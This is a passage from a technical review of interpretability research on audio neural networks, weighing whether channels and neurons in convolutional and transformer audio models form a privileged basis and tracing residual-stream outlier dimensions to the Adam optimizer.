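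None of the controls addresses the choice of axes. A physiologist has reason to record a neuron whatever it responds to, because it is a physical cell, but a network's channel is one axis among many. If a layer's outputs were rotated, each new unit's average activity would be a weighted sum of the original channels' averages. When all the channels in a layer prefer slow modulation, the rotated units will mostly prefer it too.

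Koumura and colleagues also define tuning leniently, calling a curve band-pass if it isn't flat, low-pass or high-pass. A unit with one peak at 8 cycles per second and a slightly lower one at 64 would count as band-pass with a best rate of 8, even if it were a mixture of two differently tuned channels. Their results describe how each layer represents modulation, but drawing many conclusions about individual channels would require a stricter measure of single peaks.

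### Selective units and the choice of axes

The nine papers differ a lot in how they control for chance:

| Study | Object of study | Link to sounds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | First-layer filters | Spectrum of the weights | None |
| Aytar and colleagues | First-layer filters; last hidden layer | Shape of the weights; top clips | None for units |
| *Look, Listen and Learn* | 512 pooled channels | Classes of the top five clips | Untrained network |
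| Dong | Channels after the second pooling layer | Regression on the spectrogram | Receptive fields of real neurons, by eye |
| Krug and Stober, topographic maps | Regions of nine filters | Average responses; optimised inputs | None |
| Krug and Stober, activation profiles | Neurons, alone and in groups of five | Average responses; optimised inputs | None for neurons |
| Koumura and colleagues | All channels in 13 layers | Responses to modulated noise | Untrained network; shuffled labels; scrambled sound; copying task |
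| Beguš and Zhou | Average of all channels | Regression curves for words and sounds | None for the direction |
| Kim and colleagues | Channels averaged over a clip | Responses to music and other sounds | Untrained network; shuffled labels; hand-designed filters; ablation of other units |

Together, *Look, Listen and Learn*, Kim and colleagues, and Koumura and colleagues make a strong case that training produces selective channels. None of them compares the stored axes with rotated ones, so their results don't establish the stronger claim that channels are the right parts to divide a layer into.

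The earlier example of two ReLU neurons, where barks lie along (0.71, 0.71), illustrates the gap. If other sounds produce little activity, both neurons are selective for barks. Ablating either one halves the projection onto the bark direction, which could easily harm performance. Each neuron passes the tests for selectivity and importance, but calling the pair two bark detectors would be misleading.

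Some of the other evidence in these papers doesn't depend on the axes. *Look, Listen and Learn* and Kim and colleagues both plot clips in two dimensions and find that similar sounds cluster. The plots use distances between activation vectors, which a rotation preserves. Khosla and colleagues observe that neuroscientists increasingly compare brains and networks by the geometry of whole populations and disregard the tuning of single neurons. *Alignment of auditory artificial networks with massive individual fMRI brain data* (2025) also takes a population view, training an auditory network to predict people's brain activity. Better predictions would show that the network's representation has improved, but not that its units have become more meaningful.

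The best reason to expect that channels matter in these audio networks comes from image networks. Besides the rotation tests on AlexNet and ResNet, *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compares the units of separately trained convolutional image networks on their stored axes and on gradually rotated ones. It concludes that such networks tend to converge on similar but not identical axes in both early and late layers. Audio networks with ReLUs have the same kind of symmetry, so it would be surprising if their axes were completely arbitrary. The size of the channels' advantage over arbitrary directions is unknown, but Krug and Stober's results suggest that it may be modest for phonemes.

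Kim and colleagues' experiment would be a good place to measure it. A researcher could rotate the final channels, select the top 12.5% of the new units by music-selectivity index, and remove those directions from the activations instead of setting channels to zero. The index still works after a rotation, but the ratio of responses doesn't, because rotated units can have negative averages. If the rotated units were about as selective and removing them did about as much damage, the original result would describe how the layer as a whole represents music. If the stored channels were clearly more selective and removing them did clearly more damage across many rotations, that would be direct evidence that a convolutional audio network aligns a meaningful property with its units.

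## What unit studies of audio transformers found

A transformer contains feed-forward neurons, whose axes are privileged, and vectors whose axes are arbitrary, such as the AST's residual stream. The conclusions a unit study supports about a transformer therefore depend on which part of the model its units come from.

### Where the units sit

Most of the studies use feed-forward neurons. A model the size of the AST has 3,072 of them per layer. Kawamura and colleagues examined M2D, a general-purpose audio transformer that learns without labels by predicting masked parts of its input. They describe their units only as activations inside the encoder blocks, but they switch a unit off by setting the output of its activation function to zero, which shows that the units are feed-forward neurons. Their method comes from *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024), a study of text models that defines a neuron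 as one column of the first feed-forward matrix followed by a nonlinearity. *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) also examines feed-forward neurons, in MelHuBERT, a simplified HuBERT that takes spectrograms as input. *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (Lin, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) extends this method to speakers and to wav2vec 2.0.

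Two studies of emotion use audio-language models, which are large language models that also accept recordings. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, studied how such models recognise emotion, and Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, studied how they produce it. The feed-forward layers of these models compute

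W_o(g ⊙ v), with g = SiLU(u),

where u and v are two linear functions of the input, SiLU is another smooth relative of ReLU, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Both studies record the gate g. Its axes are privileged twice over, by the SiLU and by the multiplication. But g is only half of what a neuron contributes. If a neuron's gate is 2 and its value in v is −1.5, the neuron adds −3 times its output vector to the stream. A positive gate therefore shows that the neuron is open, but not what it adds.

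Wu and colleagues, whose method labels units automatically, are the exception. An appendix accounts for 55,346 units in their AST, and that number gives away which layers they pooled:

12 × (3,072 + 768 + 768) + 50 = 55,346.

The 50 are the output units, one per class of sound. The two 768s in each layer are most likely the outputs of attention and of the feed-forward part, neither of which has a nonlinearity after it. If so, a third of the units in the study are coordinates that the architecture leaves arbitrary. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but it is hard to see what else would give exactly that total.

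Wu and colleagues don't specify whether they read the 3,072 values before or after GELU. The choice doesn't affect which single responses are strongest, because GELU preserves the order of positive numbers. It could change the ranking of clips if the method first averages a unit's activation over each clip.

| Study | Model | Units | After an activation function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | AST, BEATs | Outputs of linear layers | Probably not for a third of the AST's units |
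| Kawamura and colleagues | M2D | 3,072 per layer | Yes |
| Lin and colleagues, property neurons | MelHuBERT and others | 3,072 per layer | Yes |
| Lin and colleagues, speaker neurons | MelHuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 | 3,072 per layer | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues, both studies | Audio-language models | Gates in the decoder | Yes |

### Describing units in words

Wu and colleagues present their work as the first of its kind for acoustic models. That needs some qualification, since the reference list of *PARP* (2021), a paper on pruning speech recognisers, already includes a neuron-level analysis of speech models by Chowdhury, Durrani and Ali. What Wu and colleagues added was a way to describe tens of thousands of units without anyone listening to the clips. The method runs in three stages:

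1. Play a collection of clips to the network and find those that activate a unit most strongly.
2. Have an audio-captioning model describe each of these clips in words.
3. Give the captions to a large language model and ask it to summarise what the clips have in common.

The summary becomes the unit's description, so anything the captioning model leaves out is lost. For example, a unit that responds to a particular rate of repetition will get a poor description if the captions only name sources such as "a clock" or "a woodpecker".

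To check the method, Wu and colleagues applied it to output units, whose correct labels are known. Accuracy reached 100% in one set-up and 76% and 58% in two others, where guessing among 50 classes would give 2%. Each output unit has a definite meaning because training compares it with the label for its class, and the class with the highest output becomes the prediction. Any rotation of the outputs would therefore ruin the predictions. The test measures how well the method labels units that have a definite meaning, but it doesn't show whether the hidden units have one.

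Wu and colleagues themselves rated the descriptions of 120 middle-layer neurons. The average was 3.49 out of 5, which is hard to interpret unless the raters also score descriptions of random directions, generated the same way and mixed in without labels. If those also scored about 3.5, the ratings would reflect how fluent the descriptions are.

The pruning experiment is more informative. Wu and colleagues used the descriptions to find the neurons related to a class, removed them, and measured how much the network's confidence changed for that class and for the other classes.

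| Network and pruning | Change for the target class | Change for other classes |
|---|---|---|
| AST, neurons chosen by description | −10.73 | −6.83 |
| AST, random neurons | −13.52 | −13.48 |

Pruning the neurons that the descriptions link to a class harms that class more than the others, by 3.90, whereas random pruning affects both about equally. But most of the damage is not specific to the class, and random pruning did more damage overall. If both removed the same number of neurons, the neurons linked to a class are less important than average.

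The result nearly disappeared in BEATs, another audio transformer. The gap between target and other classes was 0.10 when its self-supervised layers stayed frozen and only a classifier on top was trained for the task. Either the descriptions were wrong, or they were right but the network didn't use the neurons for one class more than another. Captions of a neuron's top clips can't show which is true, because the clips that activate a neuron most strongly may differ from the ones on which the network mostly uses it. The toy networks in Elhage and colleagues' work had the same problem.

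Wu and colleagues pooled the AST's layers. If a third of its units have arbitrary axes, their data already allow a rough comparison between privileged and unprivileged units in one network. Splitting the ratings and pruning results by layer type would take little work. It wouldn't replace a rotation test, since the layers also differ in width and function, but a large difference in favour of the 3,072 feed-forward units would suggest that those units have a privileged basis.

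### Class-specific neurons in M2D

Kawamura and colleagues avoid descriptions and ask how often a neuron is active for each class of sound. For neuron n and class c, let P(c) be the share of clips from class c for which the neuron's activation is above zero. They divide each P(c) by the sum over all classes, so that the results add up to 1, and calculate the entropy

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the rescaled share. A low entropy means that the neuron's activity is concentrated in few classes.

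Suppose there are three classes, namely dogs, coughs and rain:

| Neuron | Dogs | Coughs | Rain | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.64 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.10 |
| C | 8% | 1% | 1% | 0.64 |

Neuron A is fairly specific to dogs, and neuron B isn't specific at all. Neuron C has the same entropy as A, although it is silent for 92% of dog clips, because the rescaling removes the overall level of activity. The measure also ignores the strength of a response, so a neuron that is slightly positive for every clip but ten times as active for dogs gets the same score as B.

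Kawamura and colleagues deal with the first problem by filtering. They drop the least active 5% of neurons, keep the 1% or 2% with the lowest entropy, depending on the task, and assign neurons to a class if their activation probability for that class is in the top 5%. The entropy step always keeps about the same number of neurons. M2D has 36,864, so a 1% cut-off leaves roughly 350 to 370, and it would leave as many in an untrained network. Evidence of specialization therefore has to come from which classes these neurons cover and what happens without them, not from the fact that some neurons count as class-specific.

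Kawamura and colleagues compared M2D with a network of the same design trained on AudioSet labels. They used eight datasets of sounds, speech and music, and neither network was trained on labels from any of them. M2D had at least one class-specific neuron for nearly every class, while the supervised network had at least one for an average of 87% of classes.

| Collection | M2D: classes covered | Supervised: classes covered | M2D: neurons per class | Supervised: neurons per class |
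|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 (everyday sounds) | 98% | 94% | 37.9 | 24.7 |
| GISE-51 (everyday sounds) | 100% | 80% | 42.3 | 23.4 |
| GTZAN (music genres) | 100% | 75% | 70.2 | 48.1 |
| VoxCeleb1 (gender and nationality) | 100% | 49% | 28.7 | 8.4 |
| VoxForge (languages) | 100% | 100% | 199.2 | 106.7 |
| Average of all eight | 100% | 87% | 101.7 | 55.2 |

The networks have the same design, so the difference must come from training. The supervised network falls furthest behind on speakers' gender and nationality, which AudioSet's labels barely cover, and does well on everyday sounds, which they cover in detail. This fits Kawamura and colleagues' explanation that supervised training ties neurons to the labelled classes.

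The number of neurons per class counts a neuron once for every class it belongs to. VoxForge has six languages with an average of 199.2 neurons each, which gives 1,195 assignments, but the entropy cut-off leaves at most about 369 neurons. Each neuron must therefore belong to more than three of the six languages on average. The same calculation gives about four of nine octaves for one synthesizer collection, so the term "class-specific" overstates how selective these neurons are. A higher count per class for M2D means that more of the neurons left by the cut-off pass the last filter, or that each passes it for more classes. It doesn't mean that M2D has more selective neurons, because the cut-off fixes their number.

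Kawamura and colleagues found that in M2D, the neurons for female speakers in one collection overlapped with those for female speakers in another, and the same was true for male speakers. In the supervised network, these neurons hardly overlapped. Octaves from two synthesizers shared neurons in both networks, mainly at the low and high ends. The neurons for angry speech overlapped with those for happy speech, which is also lively. The neurons for trains overlapped with those for wind, presumably because recordings of trains contain wind noise.

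Their explanation of the language results is less convincing. German and English shared many neurons with each other, as did Spanish, French, Italian and Russian. They link this to unstressed vowels, which Germanic languages shorten or blur more than Romance languages do. But Russian also reduces its unstressed vowels strongly, so this explanation would group it with German and English. Differences in how volunteers recorded each language might also explain the pattern.

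These results are evidence that M2D represents acoustic properties that carry over between collections. They don't show whether its neurons are privileged over other directions, because a mixed direction that tracks gender in one collection would probably track it in another.

The rest of the evidence comes from ablations. Kawamura and colleagues switched off the 22 neurons, out of 36,864, that anger and happiness share. Accuracy fell for both emotions and changed little for the others. Switching off 22 random neurons had smaller and more scattered effects. For music genres, they switched off 26 neurons shared by classical and jazz. The network had classified both genres perfectly, and they report no drop for either, but accuracy improved for country and pop. Switching off random neurons had no effect. They suggest that the network had relied too much on the shared neurons. Perhaps it had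 mistaken some country and pop clips for jazz, and removing evidence for jazz corrected the mistakes. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known, and the collection has only 100 clips per genre, so a few clips can noticeably change a genre's accuracy.

Random neurons are also a weak control because the last filter selects neurons that are often active for the target classes. Ablating these is likely to do more damage than ablating rarely active neurons, whatever either group represents. Kim and colleagues addressed this in their convolutional network by also ablating the units with the strongest average responses, but there is no such comparison for M2D.

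### Phones, gender, pitch and speakers

Lin and colleagues needed a different definition of "active" for speech models, because they didn't think that zero was a natural threshold for GELU. They rank the 3,072 neurons of a layer in each short frame of speech and call the top 1% active, which is about 31 neurons. Then they look for neurons that respond to a property such as gender:

1. For each phone (a speech sound such as the vowel [ah]), find the neurons that are active in more than 1% of its frames. They do this separately for male and female speakers.
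2. For each gender, keep the neurons that pass for at least 80% of phones.
3. Remove any neuron that passed for both genders.

The remaining neurons are the male and female *group neurons*, which together make up the *property neurons* for gender. The procedure divides pitch into three ranges, with boundaries at about 129 and 180 Hz, and phones into vowels, voiced consonants and unvoiced consonants.

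The cut-off in the first step is only chance level, since the average neuron is active in 1% of frames by definition, so most of the filtering happens in the second step. If a neuron unrelated to phones had a 50% chance of exceeding the cut-off for each of the 15 vowels, it would exceed it for 12 or more of them only about 1.8% of the time. In a layer of 3,072 such neurons, around 54 would still be wrongly counted as vowel neurons before the third step. This figure is only a rough guide to how lenient the procedure is, because real neurons differ in how active they are overall.

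The best evidence that the neurons matter comes from a version of MelHuBERT fine-tuned to identify speakers. Lin and colleagues erased what the group neurons write to the residual stream and measured the increase in errors, in percentage points:

| Neurons erased | Errors on male speakers | Errors on female speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Male group neurons | +22.43 | +2.24 |
| Female group neurons | +4.10 | +18.58 |

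There is no comparison with random neurons, but the table's two cases serve as a control, because general damage to the network could not affect men in one and women in the other. This control does not show whether the neurons respond to gender itself or to pitch. Many neurons for gender were also neurons for pitch, as one would expect when men's voices are lower on average. A comparison between high-voiced men and low-voiced women would show whether any of them track gender apart from pitch.

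Lin and colleagues also compared whole patterns of active neurons, and found that the patterns for phones of the same kind clustered together. The phone clusters were tightest in layer 8, while those for gender and pitch were tightest in the first two layers and the last one. HuBERT and WavLM, another speech model, gave broadly similar results, but wav2vec 2.0 had very loose clusters for gender and pitch. Fine-tuning for speaker identification made the gender and pitch clusters much tighter. Fine-tuning for phone recognition barely changed the phone clusters, perhaps because MelHuBERT already separated phones well.

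Lin and colleagues then used the property neurons to compress the model. A common way to prune a feed-forward layer is to remove the neurons with the smallest weights. When they protected the property neurons and removed about 80% of all neurons, the model's performance at recognising phones, identifying speakers and reconstructing pitch fell much less than with ordinary pruning.

In the 2025 study, Lin and colleagues tried to do the same for speakers. The method keeps only neurons that respond to one group and no other, so fewer neurons qualify as the number of groups grows, and with thousands of speakers almost none would. They therefore replaced individual speakers with a few automatically formed clusters. Three clusters of MelHuBERT's own features roughly separated vowels from consonants. Of two clusters of i-vectors, which are statistical summaries of a voice, one was 97% male and the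 other 90% female. The "speaker" neurons thus respond to broad types of sound and to gender, which help to identify speakers, rather than to individual people.

Accuracy at identifying speakers, in per cent, was as follows:

| Model and pruning | Unpruned | Smallest weights removed | Cluster neurons protected | Property neurons protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MelHuBERT, in one step | 63.96 | 54.08 | 62.96 | 58.27 |
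| wav2vec 2.0, in one step | 75.18 | 63.42 | 70.67 | 66.05 |
| MelHuBERT, gradual | 63.96 | 51.04 | 52.66 | 54.10 |
| wav2vec 2.0, gradual | 75.18 | 57.41 | 58.34 | 57.35 |

Pruning in one step removed roughly three-quarters of the neurons, leaving an average of 867 per layer in MelHuBERT and 780 in wav2vec 2.0. Protecting the cluster neurons recovered most of the lost accuracy. Gradual pruning, with more training between steps, went down to 512 neurons per layer, and protecting the cluster neurons then helped by only one or two points.

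Those small differences don't look reliable. In further tests with gradual pruning of MelHuBERT, Lin and colleagues protected only one of the two kinds of cluster neurons. Accuracy was 48.84% or 49.86%, below the 51.04% of ordinary pruning, which protected no neurons. If these neurons carry speaker information, protecting one kind should not lower accuracy.

The one-step results are much larger but have a different weakness. The number of cluster neurons varies between layers, so protecting them also changes how many neurons each layer keeps. Lin and colleagues matched the average number kept across layers but not the number in each layer, so some of the benefit might come from leaving more neurons in the layers that need them. Protecting the same number of random neurons in each layer would show whether it does.

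Pruning is also weaker evidence for a privileged basis than it appears. A neuron is easy to remove, whatever it represents, because it corresponds to one row of one matrix and one column of the next. A direction that mixes several neurons has no single row to delete, so engineers would prune neurons even if no feature lined up with one.

### Emotion in audio-language models

The two emotion studies compare several ways of selecting neurons, so they help in judging the other studies. In the recognition study, Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. They measured how often each decoder gate was positive while the model correctly named the emotion in a recording. For each emotion, they selected 0.5% of the gates and set them to zero on new recordings.

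If the selected neurons are specific to anger, switching them off should reduce accuracy for anger but not for other emotions. Zhao and colleagues measure this by taking the change in accuracy for the emotion the neurons were selected for and subtracting the average change for the other emotions, so a large negative number means a specific effect. The table gives this difference in percentage points, averaged over three emotional speech datasets.

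| Method of selection | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most often active for the emotion | −0.29 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Lowest entropy | 1.00 | 0.10 | −4.61 |
| Largest deviation from the neuron's average over emotions | −13.28 | −12.36 | −13.21 |
| Largest margin over the second-highest emotion | −15.25 | −12.09 | −15.33 |

The last two methods work well and the first two don't. Kawamura and colleagues adapted the entropy method for M2D, which is a reason to be cautious about the neurons they identified.

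A small example suggests why entropy does badly. Suppose one neuron is active for 4% of angry speech and never for three other emotions. Its entropy is zero, the best possible score, but switching it off can affect only 4% of angry speech. A second neuron is active 60% of the time for anger and 50% for each of the others. The entropy method ranks it lower because its entropy is close to the maximum, but the margin method ranks it higher because its margin is 10 points and the first neuron's is 4. Kawamura and colleagues' last filter removes many neurons like the first, so the problem may be less severe in M2D.

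In Audio Flamingo 3 (first row of the table), switching off the most active gates reduced accuracy by about 35 points, both on the neurons' own emotion and on the others, while switching off random gates reduced it by 0.13 points. A set of neurons can therefore do far more damage than a random set without being specific to any emotion, which is the weakness of the random control in the M2D experiment. The effect varies between models, and in Kimi-Audio switching off the most active gates changed almost nothing.

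Zhao and colleagues also tried amplifying the selected gates instead of switching them off. With the two better methods, this raised accuracy by two to three points for the emotion the neurons were selected for and slightly reduced it for other emotions. Selecting more than 0.5% of the gates made the effects stronger but less specific. Neurons selected on one collection often affected the same emotion in another, though less reliably for neutral speech. *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (2026), which extends the search to facial expressions, cites evidence that emotion neurons don't always transfer between languages.

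These neurons are in a language model that receives audio, and it isn't clear how much they have to do with sound. People choose different words when they are angry, so a neuron might respond to what a speaker says rather than how it sounds. The production study partly addresses this. Zhao and colleagues asked three models to repeat an utterance with a different emotion, and recorded gates only for attempts that kept the words almost unchanged and in which a separate classifier detected the requested emotion. Amplifying the selected neurons changed the emotion of the speech, and listeners preferred the altered versions in 62% of comparisons. But the request has to name the emotion, so the neurons could represent the instruction. The effective neurons were mostly in the middle and later layers of the language model, while similar changes to the layers that synthesise the sound had very little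 effect.

Zhao and colleagues found that very small sets of neurons missed much of the emotion and that large sets interfered with other things. Amplifying the neurons strongly also garbled the words. Emotion in these models seems to depend on many neurons, each of which also has other functions.

*Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech-Text Models* (2026) looks for language-specific neurons at three separate steps of a model's output, and distinguishes neurons that represent a language from those that control which language the model outputs. A neuron's role may therefore depend on the step, which averaging over a whole recording would hide.

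### Does self-supervision make neurons less selective?

Wu and colleagues conclude that supervised training gradually narrows what neurons respond to, while self-supervised training encourages polysemantic neurons. This appears to contradict Kawamura and colleagues, who find more class-specific neurons in a self-supervised network than in a supervised one.

Much of the conflict comes from the measures. Wu and colleagues measure how varied the clips that activate a neuron most strongly are, and they draw a conclusion about neurons in general. Kawamura and colleagues discard about 98% or 99% of neurons before counting, so a network full of polysemantic neurons could still score well if its most selective few hundred covered many classes. A neuron shared by several classes also adds more to their count. One that passes the filters for German, English and Russian adds one to each of the three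 classes. If it became specific to German, the total would fall by two, and English or Russian might lose its only neuron. M2D's higher count is therefore what one would expect if its neurons were less specific, as Wu and colleagues claim.

The tests also differ in whether the supervised network was trained on the classes being tested. Wu and colleagues' AST has an output for each of 50 classes and was trained to make the same distinctions that the test measures. Kawamura and colleagues test their supervised network on classes for which it never had labels. Supervised training could well narrow neurons to the labelled classes and leave other distinctions, such as nationality, without dedicated neurons, which would explain both results.

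I put more weight on the M2D comparison as evidence about training because its two networks share a design. The AST and BEATs differ in more than their supervision, and the pooled layers include units whose axes have no special meaning. Neither study measures how specific a typical feed-forward neuron is in two networks that differ only in their training. Running the M2D comparison on all neurons and reporting the whole distribution of entropies, rather than the lowest 1%, would measure this.

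### Rotated axes as the missing control

Like the convolutional studies, these studies never compare the stored axes with rotated ones. Their controls are random neurons, small-weight pruning, other emotions or another network. The results show that sets of neurons carry information the model uses, but not that neurons carry it better than other directions would.

Counting positive activations can give misleading entropies after a rotation, so the comparison needs some care. Suppose one neuron is active only for dogs and another only for rain, so that a dog gives (3, 0) and rain gives (0, 2). Rotating these vectors by 45 degrees gives (2.12, 2.12) and (−1.41, 1.41). The first new unit is positive for dogs and never for rain, so its entropy is zero and it looks like a perfect dog detector, although it is an equal mixture of both neurons. The second is positive for both sounds and has the highest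 possible entropy. Zero is a meaningful threshold for a neuron because of its activation function, but it is arbitrary for a mixture. A fairer test would give every unit, original or rotated, a threshold that it exceeds equally often. It would then compare the entropies themselves rather than count low-entropy units, since a percentile cut-off selects the same number of units in any basis.

Ablation is easier to adapt to other axes, because a researcher can remove rotated directions instead of neurons. The emotion studies suggest how large the difference between the two might be. If one direction in a layer represents anger, its squared coordinates add up to 1 in any set of perpendicular axes, so each square is that axis's share of the direction. When the axes are random relative to that direction, the 0.5% with the largest shares hold only about 5% of it, by a standard normal approximation.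 Removing them should weaken anger slightly. If anger instead lies mostly along a few neurons, removing the top 0.5% of neurons could erase nearly all of it.

When Zhao and colleagues removed 0.5% of the gates, accuracy on the relevant emotion fell by 12 to 15 points. That seems like a large drop from removing 5% of a direction, and it is the best hint in these studies that a property of speech aligns at least partly with a transformer's neurons. It is only a hint because small losses in each of 28 layers can add up, and many recordings may be close calls that a slight change in the model would reclassify. Repeating the experiment with the best 0.5% of rotated axes would show whether the drop reflects alignment with neurons or these other effects.

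## Whether residual stream coordinates are arbitrary in practice

If nothing in a transformer distinguishes the axes of its residual stream, each feature should point in a random direction relative to them. A random unit vector in d dimensions has entries of magnitude about 1/√d, which is about 0.028 in a stream of 1,280 numbers. A feature of strength 100 would then change a typical coordinate by only about 2.8, and no coordinate should stand out.

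In trained language models, the residual stream coordinates don't look arbitrary. A few take extreme values, which Tim Dettmers found could be up to 20 times as large as those of any other coordinate. It is surprising that these large features lie along the coordinate axes, though not that the models contain them.

### Outlier dimensions and kurtosis

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues examined a language model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. They counted the coordinates whose absolute value exceeded 6 at least once in a test batch of 128 sequences, each 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 of these *outlier dimensions*, with more in later layers.

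The pattern persists in newer models. *OCGQuant* (2026) describes outliers that stay in the same few channels from token to token. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) found that outlier channels appear early in training, mostly in the inputs of layers that read from the residual stream.

The cut-off of 6 is arbitrary, so Elhage and colleagues also used *kurtosis*, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For the coordinates x₁ to x_d of one activation vector, with average μ, it is

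kurtosis = mean of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / (mean of (xᵢ − μ)²)².

Without a privileged basis, the expected kurtosis is 3. A standard way to draw a random direction is to draw each coordinate from the same normal distribution and then rescale the vector to length 1. If every feature has a random direction, the coordinates of an activation vector are therefore sums of normally distributed numbers, so they are also normally distributed and have a kurtosis of 3.

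A single coordinate can greatly change the kurtosis. If 1,279 coordinates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and the last one is 20, the kurtosis is about 74. A random rotation spreads the 20 over all the coordinates and brings the kurtosis back to about 3. In Elhage and colleagues' model, the kurtosis was likewise far above 3 on the stored axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

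A kurtosis above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, but a value of 3 doesn't rule one out, because features that lie exactly along the axes could have normally distributed strengths. Kurtosis also doesn't show what the large coordinates represent.

### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

LayerNorm treats the axes slightly differently from other directions, so Elhage and colleagues trained a model using RMSNorm with one gain shared by all coordinates. This model performed as well as the original, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

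Rounding was another possible cause, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Adding a very small number to a very large one loses digits, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, the researchers rotated the stream of a trained model and adjusted all the matrices that read from it or write to it. The rotation changed the test loss, which had been about 3.02, by much less than training from a different random starting point would have.

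That left the possibility that rounding matters during training. They trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In the *shared rotation* model, every layer reads the stream through the same rotation and writes back through its inverse. In the *independent rotations* model, every read and write has its own rotation. The rotations don't limit what the models can compute, and both models learned as well as the ordinary one.

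| Model | Coordinates of the stream | Coordinates that enter the feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Heavy tails | Heavy tails |
| Shared rotation | Kurtosis almost exactly 3 | Heavy tails, much like the ordinary model |
| Independent rotations | Kurtosis almost exactly 3 | Small tails, mainly in early layers |

The outliers thus follow the axes in which the layers store their weights, not the axes of the stream itself. They also depend on many layers using the same axes, since a single layer produces only a small effect. All the models performed equally well, so special axes look like a side effect of training rather than something a transformer needs.

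### Why Adam depends on the axes

What remained was Adam, the optimizer that trains most transformers. Plain gradient descent changes the parameters by −ηg, where g is the gradient and η is the learning rate. Adam keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient and a running average v of its square, and changes that parameter by

−η m / √v,

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division happens separately for each parameter, much as ReLU acts separately on each coordinate.

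Suppose a model has two parameters and its first gradient is (3, 1). Gradient descent moves the parameters by −η(3, 1). On Adam's first step, m/√v is the sign of each gradient component, so Adam moves the parameters by −η(1, 1).

In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient for the same two parameters is (1.41, 2.83). Gradient descent moves by −η(1.41, 2.83), which is −η(3, 1) in the original axes, as before. Adam again moves by −η(1, 1) in the rotated axes, which is −η(1.41, 0) in the original axes, so it now changes only the first parameter, although the loss and the starting point are the same.

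If the architecture permits rotations and the random starting weights favour no direction, gradient descent is equally likely to produce any orientation of the stream. Adam favours some orientations over others because it averages gradients along the axes in which the weights are stored. This would explain why the outliers in the shared rotation model appeared in the basis where the layers compute. Elhage and colleagues attributed the outliers to Adam only tentatively, because they had ruled out other explanations but hadn't trained a model with a different optimizer.

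In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained versions of the language model GPT-2 with different optimizers and measured the kurtosis of the residual stream. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 70 with RMSProp, which, like Adam, scales updates using a running average of squared gradients. It was about 3 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies plain gradient descent to small batches of data.

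The SGD model also learned most slowly and ended up the least accurate, but two other results make it unlikely that outliers appear only in well-trained models. Kaul and colleagues designed OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before it calculates Adam's averages. Combined with a change to attention, it reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 in one comparison without making the model less accurate. The change to attention alone had not removed the outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found that, in a small image classifier, SGD learned as fast as Adam but produced lower kurtosis. Shampoo and SOAP, two optimizers that rescale gradients along rotated axes, were also less prone to outliers.

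The approach seems to work in larger models too. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that Park and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with an optimizer chosen to avoid privileged bases, and that the usual outliers didn't appear.

The reason Adam makes a few coordinates so large is less clear. The two-parameter example shows only that Adam's updates depend on the choice of axes, and one might even expect dividing by the size of the gradient to keep coordinates similar. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) argues that an optimizer with a separate scale for each parameter is bad at adjusting correlated channels together, so variance builds up in single channels. Its proof that SOAP raises kurtosis no faster than such an optimizer covers only the main term of the growth, and the paper studies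 image compression.

### Large coordinates with little to say

A coordinate can stand out without describing the input. If one coordinate is always between 19 and 21 and another is always between −1 and 1, the first is an outlier, but both vary by the same amount and can carry as much information. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels* found a similar pattern in language models, where outlier channels differed from the others mainly by a shift in their values rather than a wider spread. Kaul and colleagues saw outliers in the same channels for every input they tried, and suspect that these channels don't correspond to any meaningful feature.

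Very large activations may still be useful to the model. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing to contribute has to put its weight somewhere. It can attend mostly to a token with a very small value vector, and very large activations seem to help create such a token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes these *massive activations*, which occur at very few tokens, from outlier features, which are large at many. In two LLaMA 2 models, the two occurred in different coordinates.

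*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether language models would stop producing massive activations if they had a separate, protected channel for their answer. The models produced massive activations again inside the new channel, at the start token and in a fixed dimension. The paper takes this as evidence that massive activations have a function.

This is consistent with the evidence about Adam. A head that needs a large vector can use (20, 0) or (14.1, 14.1) equally well, because both have the same length and the next matrix can read either. The vector's function can explain why it is large, and the optimizer can explain why it lies along an axis.

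### Outliers in Whisper

In *Outlier Reduction with Gated Attention for Improved Post-training Quantization*, Wagner, Baumann and colleagues (2024) looked for the same behaviour in speech recognition. They trained smaller "student" models to imitate the large version of Whisper, starting from copies of some of its layers. In a student with 24 encoder layers, they examined the 1,280 coordinates of the self-attention output in the last decoder layer. Coordinates 819 and 1054 accounted for about 15% of all values more than six standard deviations from the mean. If these outliers were spread evenly, two coordinates would account for about 0.16%.

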